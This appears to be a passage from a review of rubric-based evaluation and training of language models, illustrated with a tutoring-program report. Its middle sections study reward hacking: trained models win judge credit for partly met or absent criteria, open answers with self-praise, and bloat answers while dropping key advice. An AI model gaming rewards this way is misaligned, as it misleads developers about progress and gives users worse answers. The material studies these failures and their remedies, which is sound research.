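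Sun and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy of human-written rubrics on RubricBench. They argue that models describe good answers in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", which fit both answers in a closely matched pair. Their system instead looks for criteria that distinguish the answers in about 36,600 pairs with recorded preferences. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria, learns how much each one matters, and picks six for each new request. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 59.0% with rubrics the model wrote itself, 82.8% with the system's rubrics, and 83.1% with human rubrics. Using a stronger model was not enough, as the newer GPT-5.4 reached only 60.3% with its own rubrics.

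This success depended on a large record of preferences. Some of it came from a collection that also supplied requests to RubricBench, though Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped. An assistant has no comparable record of what this chief has accepted or rejected. Although the system's rubrics and the human ones were equally accurate, they gave different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. In one pair, a user had asked for a polished version of a personal statement. The system rated a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten statement because none of its chosen criteria covered whether the answer had done the task.

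Tkachenko and colleagues tried to find gaps in rubrics without using human preferences. Their system writes five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. A model then writes an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer shown only the request and that answer looks for anything missing, and the system turns relevant omissions into new criteria. This automates the counterexample test. Another step does the same with deliberately bad answers.

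Two rounds of this process modestly raised the average correlation with experts' rankings on four benchmarks, from 0.364 to 0.428. Refinement can therefore help when it draws on how a rubric scores actual answers, unlike the plain self-revision that failed in RubricBench. The finished system agreed with people on 59.8% of the RubricBench pairs where its scores clearly favored one answer. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

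*GenRubric* (2026) also reports closer agreement with expert scores after training models to write rubrics that hold up when compared with other rubrics for the same request. This comparison can reveal a concern that appears in only some of the model's attempts, but not one missing from all of them.

Experts can contribute general guidance instead of writing each rubric themselves. In Lee and colleagues' system, experts set rules for evidence and scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values and writes the criteria, and Claude Opus 5 checks them. Depending on the benchmark, the generated rubrics included 41% to 81% of the expert-written criteria with the same expected value. Three of the developers' in-house analysts compared generated and expert-written rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. Some of the expert-written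 rubrics contained confirmed errors.

These rubrics may still rest on the wrong reading of a question. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their automated review doesn't show whether the system read an ambiguous question as its author intended. Nor does a rubric's appearance reliably indicate its quality. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a case in which the better-looking of two rubrics led to the worse answer.

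### Meeting one list without meeting the other

Two rubrics can rank a set of answers similarly and still disagree about how to improve any one of them. To test this, Skalnes and colleagues took 105 health questions with physician-written rubrics and had GPT-5.6 Terra answer them. Three other models wrote rubrics of their own. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited each answer, changing as little as possible, so that it met every criterion in a model's rubric. The researchers counted how many of the physicians' criteria the answer had failed before and now passed:

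improvement = net number of physicians' criteria newly passed / number failed before the edit

The improvement was 11% with rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three models, and statistically indistinguishable from zero with those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When GPT-5.6 Terra instead edited the answers to fail every criterion in a model's rubric, the edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met.

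Experiments that edited answers one criterion at a time suggest why. When an answer initially failed a model-written criterion, editing it to meet that criterion made no difference on the physicians' rubric in 82% to 87% of cases. When an answer already met a criterion, editing it to fail made no difference in 47% to 57% of cases. Models and physicians apparently share many basic requirements, which a good answer already meets, but disagree more about what is still missing.

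Answers edited to meet all of the physicians' criteria gained little on the models' rubrics, so the mismatch ran in both directions. The experiment doesn't show that the physicians were always right. The physicians' rubrics scored physician-written answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time, so experts' criteria may also miss what makes an answer good.

A model-written checklist would be most useful to the chief for catching a bad report. If the report has no reading scores, the chief would probably notice with either the model's list or their own. But if the assistant keeps revising a decent report until it meets every item on the assistant's own list, the chief may find the report no more useful than before. The same concern arises on a larger scale when developers train models to satisfy such lists.

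## What happens when models are trained on checklists

A flawed rubric can do much more harm when developers train a model on its scores than when it grades one finished report, because the model learns to write reports that suit the rubric. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually produces more answers like those that scored well. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from checking the final answer. An open-ended request has no final answer to check, so developers often use a rubric score instead.

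### How rubric rewards work

Training repeats four steps, usually hundreds of times:

1. The model receives a request and writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric.
2. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A formula turns these verdicts into a reward for each answer.
4. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

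The most common formula is the same weighted sum that developers use for grading, which divides the weight of the credited criteria by the total weight. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward, R, with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a rubric for reports on the tutoring program gives 5 points for comparing enrolled pupils with similar pupils who had no tutor. Seven easy criteria, such as naming the reading test and quoting a parent, are worth 1 point each. The model writes four reports.

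| Report | Makes the comparison | Easy criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 6/12 = 50% | +0.63 |
| B | No | 7 | 7/12 = 58% | +1.26 |
| C | No | 4 | 4/12 = 33% | −0.63 |
| D | No | 3 | 3/12 = 25% | −1.26 |

Report B lacks the one thing the chief needs but makes up the lost points on easy criteria, so training reinforces it twice as strongly as Report A. A report that met all eight criteria would be good, and it would score 100%. But a model can learn to quote a parent much more easily than to find a fair comparison group, and each easy point raises the reward just as reliably.

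### Goodhart's law

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) repeats the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 work by Hoskin, and many of the law's key ideas to Campbell in 1969 and the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. One way this can happen is surrogation, in which managers mistake a measure for the goal. In reinforcement learning, it can happen without anyone making that mistake, because the algorithm optimizes the measure directly.

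Training on an imperfect reward often improves behavior at first, then makes it worse past some threshold, a pattern described in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The paper also cites theoretical work from 2020 showing that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward that includes only some of the features that matter can lead to arbitrarily bad results. This is a severe form of the coverage problem.

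We can think of each rubric score as true quality plus an error. The harm from optimizing the score depends partly on which of the two more often takes extreme values. If exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error, the highest-scoring answers will still be good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains that when exceptional errors are more common, the highest scores come mainly from error, and pushing the score further can lower quality. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't rule out rubric rewards, but it makes a rising rubric score poor evidence of improvement.

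### The case for rubrics

Developers adopted rubric rewards because they often work better than the alternatives. One alternative is to train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, but such models tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Another is to have a judge model score each answer out of 10.

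Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical requests. They tested it on HealthBench, 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on marks out of 10. HealthBench may favor models trained on rubrics, since it also grades with rubrics. But in a parallel experiment on science, rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice questions, by up to 7%.

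Rubrics were most useful when they drew on expert knowledge. In a smaller experiment, the model scored 23.9% after training on marks given without a rubric, and 32.0% with rubrics that another model had written from the requests alone. It scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model could also see a reference answer, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. Using one generic rubric for every request worked worse than tailoring a rubric to each one.

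In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote checklists for 130,000 requests from real conversations and trained a similar small model to prefer whichever of two answers scored higher. The model improved on all five benchmarks, while the other methods they tried had mixed results. Three of the benchmarks test whether an answer follows explicit instructions, which a checklist can take straight from the request, but the chief's question contains none.

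Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that meets every requirement, but their reward is a weighted average, so an answer that fails one requirement can compensate with high scores on others and still win. In early experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without off-topic material.

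### When the judge gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this training goes wrong. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the developer wanted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science requests. In each run, either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each answer met. Three more capable models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

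Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

| Newly credited criteria that the reference judges rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

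By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent new progress was false. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as correct if even one reference judge approved it. HealthBench scores also declined with the weak judge, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong judge, they rose for longer and stayed near their peak. The share of false credits still rose by about 25 points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

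The researchers used a model to sort 53,447 false credits into three types. The tutoring examples here are invented.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them. A report gives the gains of enrolled pupils but not those of similar pupils, and still gets credit for "gives the gains of both groups".
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the answer leaves out or only implies. A report never explains why the comparison group is fair, but the judge assumes that the evaluators had a reason.
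- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts something related to what the criterion requires. A report compares enrolled pupils with the citywide average, and the judge counts this as a comparison with similar pupils.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Errors of the first type should be less common if each criterion tests only one thing, but a judge can still credit content that isn't there.

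In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only said that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

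Self-praise can also raise an answer's score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes answers that open by calling their own advice "the most relevant", which often convinces a judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that such answers scored lower when a judge regraded them under instructions not to give credit for merely claiming to be correct.

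### When the criteria leave something out

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

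The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Average rating | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it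 could mislead.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric from the same collection that asks for much more than the question does. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria. One calls for an answer that keeps to the age range, but others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A parent who only wanted to know the age would have to search for it in an answer that met these other requirements.

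The imbalance in the rubrics may not be the cause, since the evidence is correlational and nobody retrained the model on rebalanced rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, and their tests with larger models covered only the judge's errors. Their reference judges are also models, although these agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another in similar studies. The judges without the rubric still had some criteria, because their instructions covered concision and relevance and told them to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors.

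The effect was also milder on HealthBench and in science. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight is for things to avoid, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points after training. In science, training with the strong judge lowered the rating by 0.31 points.

### When easy criteria make up for a missing essential

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains the same reversal differently. It argues that the weighted sum causes much of the harm, because points for easy criteria can make up for points lost on the one that matters, as in the tutoring example. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained on such a sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

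The researchers measured this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a model could drop the key advice, mention one more item and still earn a higher reward.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using different ways of calculating the reward, and scored the results on two sets of criteria. One set resembles the detailed rubrics used in training. The other, which they kept out of training, contains broader criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

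| Reward used in training | Detailed criteria | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also name disqualifying faults | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who sees the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

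Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while making the answers much shorter recovered almost none. How the scores are combined therefore matters a good deal in medicine. But even the best version scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, partly because points from one group can still make up for failure in another.

Scores also depend on how the criteria are grouped. In the tutoring example, suppose one group contains the comparison and the one easy criterion that Report A meets, and a second contains the other six easy criteria. Reports A and B then tie at 50%. If the first group instead required the comparison and three easy criteria, Report A would score zero and Report B 33%. An all-or-nothing rule protects the essential criterion only if the developer knows which other criteria to group with it.

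Scores on the held-out measure fell most in medicine. With the weighted sum, they also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers couldn't explain the improvement.

### Changing the rubric during training

Other remedies keep the weighted sum but change what goes into it. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria as training proceeds. At each step, a model compares answers from the current and an earlier version of the model being trained, and turns any important differences into new criteria. For example, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds a useful remark that the reaction is specific to the gas, and another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The original rubric scores both answers equally, but comparing them can reveal the difference.

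This method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. Rezaei and colleagues present it as a step toward the full set of criteria and don't expect it to recover all of them. The model that writes the new criteria must base each one on something in the answers. If no version of the tutoring report compares enrolled pupils with similar pupils who weren't enrolled, that comparison can't become a criterion.

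In Rubric Dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues score all the answers to a request on the same random subset of its rubric at each training step, so no single trick earns points every time. Without dropout, the training judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on new medical questions climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 60% did more harm than good, and so did giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished between the answers.

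Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, scores fell 16.4 points from their peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment could do about as well without dropout. Finding that moment normally takes a stronger judge, which in this experiment cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the trained model itself. They had the model write answers while it could see a rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores.

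Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that gains on some qualities can also offset losses on others that the rubric does include. As total scores rose in training on chat requests, concision scores steadily fell because the concision criteria carried little weight. The researchers grouped the criteria into a few broad qualities, compared answers on each quality separately and weighted the qualities equally. Late in training, this beat the ordinary rubric reward by 1.9 to 9.0 points on four benchmarks. Rubric Dropout gained 1.3 to 4.2 points in the same tests. Equal weighting can't help with a quality that has no criteria, and each rubric covered only two to five qualities.

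Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, 3.1 points more than the best competing method. Models trained on them did best on 13 of 15 measures.

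This is the counterexample test again, and the results support using concrete cases. When the first model described possible flaws instead of writing a flawed answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, barely above the 70.1% for unrevised rubrics. The study didn't track whether quality declined over a long training run, so its evidence on reward hacking is indirect. The method also depends on the second model detecting the flaw. If that model lacks the information that the chief set up tutoring for struggling readers, it may approve a report about all enrolled pupils.

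Fan and Yoon try to stop judges from giving credit for missing content. Their judge scores whether an answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, the system also clarifies criteria that answers have exploited. Accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed judge, but the gain on difficult HealthBench cases was only about 3 points. The revisions must keep the meaning of the original rubric, which prevents new drift but also preserves any misreading in the first version.

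### Comparing the parts with the whole

Since a rubric can't show what it leaves out, the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found suggests a general test. Judges choose between two answers using the rubric, then choose again by considering each answer as a whole. The results below for the medical model count only the 432 prompts on which a majority of judges picked a winner both times.

| | Whole answer: untrained model better | Whole answer: trained model better |
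|---|---|---|
| Rubric: untrained model better | 51 | 8 |
| Rubric: trained model better | 304 | 69 |

The two methods agreed on only 28% of prompts, and nearly all the disagreements ran in the same direction. If the judges had merely been inconsistent, the disagreements should have been more evenly split.

A developer can separate the possible causes of a disagreement. If a stronger judge using the same rubric reaches a different verdict, the original judge probably applied the criteria badly. If the verdict stays the same, the developer can ask what made the other answer better as a whole. If no criterion mentions that quality, the rubric has a gap; otherwise, the criterion's weight is probably too low or points from other criteria offset it.

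Overall judgments also have faults. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Depending on which judge they used, a developer could have concluded that training had worked very well or that it had failed. Overall judgments also gave worse results than rubrics in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, so replacing a rubric with an overall judgment isn't a safe solution.

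Some of the best results came from combining a checklist with an overall judgment. Gunjal and colleagues' best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of 10, much as Kahneman's interviewers scored six traits before forming an overall impression. Xia and colleagues instead took an overall preference score, removed the part that the rubric scores could predict, and rewarded what was left. On chat requests, this worked better than using either score alone or simply combining them.

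For a question like the chief's, the most useful overall judgment comes from the person who has to act on the answer. The assistant could show the chief two short reports, without their rubric scores, and ask which would help more in deciding on renewal. If the chief repeatedly picks the report with the lower score, the assistant should ask why before anyone uses the rubric to revise more reports or train a model.

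## Research assistants and unstated needs

By the time the chief compares two finished reports, the assistant has already chosen its sub-questions and researched them. Commercial research assistants choose their sub-questions early, when they turn a request into a plan, so a need the user leaves unstated may never become a sub-question.

### From a request to a plan

OpenAI's developer guide *Deep Research* (not the survey of the same title described earlier) lists three steps that ChatGPT follows. First, a model asks the user clarifying questions. Next, a model combines the request and the answers into more detailed instructions. The research model then follows those instructions. Developers who build on the research model get only the third step unless they add the others. Without those steps, the model starts work on whatever it receives and doesn't ask for missing information.

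In a tutorial for these developers, OpenAI (2025) suggests prompts for the first two steps. The clarifying model should ask the three to six questions that would most reduce ambiguity. The rewriting model should keep every detail the user gave and invent none. If the user left out something essential, the rewriting model should call that point open-ended and tell the researcher to accept all options. This rule stops the model from making up preferences, but it can still change the chief's question. If the instructions leave the comparison open, the researcher may accept any comparison, including one with the same pupils' scores in September.

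The tutorial's sample code shows another way to lose the original question. A user asks for help planning a trip to France and answers some clarifying questions, but the code passes only the answers to the rewriting model. This does little harm here, because the answers mention Paris, Nice, August and a budget. But if the chief's answer were "the ones who began the year behind, compared with similar pupils", a model that saw only that answer wouldn't know that the question was about tutoring.

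Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that writes a plan, saves it and gives parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel. Early versions had the same problem as factored cognition. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

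Anthropic's multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic grades reports for completeness by checking whether they cover every requested aspect, but this check wouldn't reveal a need the user never mentioned.

A report's structure can hide a missing sub-question. In *MuninAI*, the agent writes each section from its notes on one sub-question in the plan. Readers can easily trace where each section came from, but a sub-question missing from the plan leaves no empty section for them to notice.

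### What the newest assistants miss

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EVERYDAY BENCH*, tested 23 combinations of model and agent software on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. For each task, at least three people agreed in advance on what a good result required. These requirements included needs that a user would reasonably expect an assistant to cover without being told, such as advice on preparing for cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

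A judge model scored each part of the finished product from 1 to 5. An agent passed a task if its overall score was at least 85% and no part scored below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing about 55% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 49%. Across all combinations, the pass rate was 32%.

Huang and colleagues then compared four high-scoring combinations with six cheap ones to see why parts lost points. The table shows how many parts in every 100 lost points for each reason.

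| Main reason for losing points | High-scoring | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked into an unstated need | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Looked into the need but didn't report it | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Research, such as a claim its source doesn't support | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Delivery, such as a missing file or inconsistent numbers | 11.3 | 21.4 |

Unstated needs accounted for about 29% of the deductions in both groups. Research problems were more common. In the high-scoring group, 72% of the deductions were one point each.

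The first row is the closest these results come to a missing sub-question. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and wanted a quick check of the market. If local rules prohibit such rentals, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but never checked those rules.

The second row shows a different problem. A user asked for official wage figures for software developers, and GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the figures also included software testers but left this out of the table and summary it delivered. A better list of sub-questions wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had the answer. Among the high-scoring combinations, this failure was slightly more common than never looking for the information.

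The scores depend only on the finished product. A second model then reviewed the agent's messages and searches to separate needs the agent never examined from findings it failed to report. This model agreed with human labels in 92 of 100 cases, although the researchers had developed the categories from the same 100 cases. As in RubricBench, the unstated needs were outsiders' guesses about what a user would want.

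### Evidence from earlier tests

Research assistants from 2025 had similar trouble. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 requests and used them to grade the final reports of three commercial assistants. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest, at 67.7% with half credit for partly met criteria and 61.5% with no credit for them. Between 45% and 50% of failures involved unstated requirements or synthesis (connecting findings from different sources).

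That figure needs some care because Sharma and colleagues later attribute the same 45% to 50% to unstated requirements alone. They also calculated each category's share only across requests that had criteria in that category, so the shares needn't add up to 100%. Most failures on unstated requirements involved optional criteria, which suggests the assistants usually covered the basic needs and missed finer points.

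In a smaller experiment in the same study, a language model rewrote the human criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, and judge models then agreed with human graders much less. For Gemini's reports, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Short examples within the original criteria had improved agreement slightly. The longer wording looked more precise but apparently changed what the judges were checking.

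Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, used a stricter scoring rule. Former consultants graded the output of three agents on 70 tasks, using five criteria scored from 0 to 3. A response that largely answered a different question scored zero for relevance, and a zero on any criterion ruled out acceptance, so good formatting couldn't make up for missing the question, as it could under a weighted sum. The graders accepted only 12.9% to 15.7% of each agent's responses. But many tasks contained deliberate traps, such as inconsistent units, so most of the rejections may have had causes other than misunderstanding the request.

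Sometimes an assistant can discover an unstated need without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 simulated phone tasks. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to combine the left and right channels and correct an uneven volume balance. It can discover both needs by checking the phone's settings.

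The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. The evaluators could see the agent's actions as well as the final state of the phone. In 156 partly successful runs, a common problem was that the agent acted without looking for relevant context. The pass rate doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also didn't let agents ask questions. Still, the chief's assistant could look for context in the city's files, if it has access to them, and may find the memo that set up tutoring for struggling readers.

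Other researchers examine the whole research process, including the sub-questions and searches. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 555 errors in an agent's failed attempts at questions with known answers. Most were errors in finding sources. Faulty reasoning came second, and misunderstanding the problem was less common. That order might change for a question like the chief's, which leaves much more to interpret. The agent also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

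*EMBERS* (2026) examines 384 failed runs to find the earliest error that the agent never recovered from. One type of error is overlooking an essential clue in the original question. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes agents that begin with too few candidates, and others that reach the right answer from unsupported evidence. A test of the final answer alone would miss the second group. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) separates an agent's planned actions from its factual claims, so evaluators can examine the plan as well as the findings. Researchers could look for missing sub-questions by showing the plan to the person who made the open-ended request, but none of these tests includes that step.

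### Training a model to ask

An assistant can also ask about unstated needs, just as a good reply to the savings question asked for the missing interest rate. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask such questions before a research assistant begins work. In their example, someone asks for a report on AI research agents. The request could cover many technical topics, but the user is a product manager who cares only about closed-source products.

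The training has four steps:

1. The researchers start with detailed requests and remove some of the conditions, which become the user's hidden needs.
2. They add more hidden needs from the rubrics used to score reports, choosing requirements that depend on the user's preferences.
3. Language models write clarifying questions about these needs and arrange them so that later questions follow from earlier answers. This turned 50 requests into 2,347 question-and-answer turns.
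4. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learns from these dialogues and from practice with a simulated user that knows the hidden needs.

The model earns a reward for each question:

reward = 2 × similarity + format

Similarity measures how close the question is in meaning to the nearest hidden need. The format score is 1 for asking one thing, 0.5 for asking two and 0 for asking more. During practice with the simulated user, the model loses points for repeating itself or wandering off topic. After nine exchanges, another model writes a new request based on the conversation and passes it to an existing research assistant.

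The table shows overall scores for the resulting reports on 50 test requests.

| Research assistant | No questions | Its own clarifying questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | Not tested | 45.3 |
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | Not tested | 42.1 |

All four assistants did better with the trained model's questions. But the test favors this method, because some of the hidden needs came from the same rubrics used to score the reports. The simulated user knew what the rubric required and would reveal it when asked. A real user may be unsure what matters, or may want something that isn't in any rubric.

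Another test partly avoids this problem by pairing requests with profiles of real users. On that test, IntentRL's questions raised the personalization score of Gemini's reports from 6.52 to 7.06 and of Qwen's from 5.73 to 6.17. Qwen's own clarifying questions lowered its score to 4.59, so a clarifying step can also make a report worse.

Even the trained model left most needs undiscovered. About 36% of its questions matched a hidden need, and they uncovered about 27% of those needs. (The paper swaps the definitions of these two measures in one place, but only this reading fits its results for longer conversations.) OpenAI's own questions uncovered about 7%. IntentRL uncovered 14% of the needs after three exchanges and 27% after nine. With twelve exchanges, it uncovered only slightly more, and the reports got worse.

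### Asking about examples

An assistant can also ask the chief to judge described outcomes, as in the counterexample test. TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2022, uses a similar method for programming, where a short description often fits many different programs. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. The user says whether a test is correct, and the system rules out programs that conflict with the answer. In a later study with 15 programmers, participants were better at judging AI-written code when they used TiCoder.

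ClarifyGPT, a system from 2023, runs several candidate programs on the same inputs and asks the user a clarifying question only if their outputs differ.

A research assistant has no programs to run, but it can apply different readings of a question to imagined results. Suppose it is considering three readings of the chief's question:

- **Reading A:** Enrolled pupils gained more than similar pupils.
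- **Reading B:** Enrolled pupils who began the year behind gained more than similar pupils.
- **Reading C:** Tutoring produced larger gains for the money than smaller classes would.

It can then look for outcomes on which the readings disagree.

| Imagined outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled pupils gained more overall and tutoring beat smaller classes for the money, but pupils who began behind gained less than similar pupils | Working | Not working | Working |
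| All groups of enrolled pupils gained more than similar pupils, but smaller classes would have achieved more for the money | Working | Working | Not working |

If the chief calls the first outcome a success and the second a failure, only reading C fits. If the verdicts are reversed, only B fits, and if both outcomes count as successes, only A does. If the chief calls both failures, none of the three fits. Perhaps tutoring has to help the weakest pupils and also be good value. If the chief had instead chosen from a list of the three definitions, they might have picked the closest one, and the mismatch might have gone unnoticed.

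This method relies on the chief's own verdicts, unlike round-trip checking, but it can reveal only differences that the assistant has thought of. The counterexample test has the same limit.

### The costs of consulting the user

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter point out that users don't want assistants that work in the background to interrupt them with questions. A research assistant has more reason to ask, because a misunderstanding can waste tens of minutes of work. It can interrupt less often by following ClarifyGPT's rule and asking only when the possible readings of a request would lead to different plans or decisions.

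Asking for clarification more often isn't enough. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that turn ordinary questions into database queries. In one example, a user asks which coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010. The model first has to establish that "disappointing" means a losing record overall, not just in away games. It then has to establish whether to use the team's record for the full season or only for the coach's time in charge, a question that arises only after the user has answered the first.

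On requests with two such layers, Qwen2.5-72B asked a clarifying question in 60.1% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9.7%. But they asked about both layers in 1.2% and 0.6% of conversations, respectively, and no model reached 5%. A model might ask about format or dates and still miss the choice that changes the answer.

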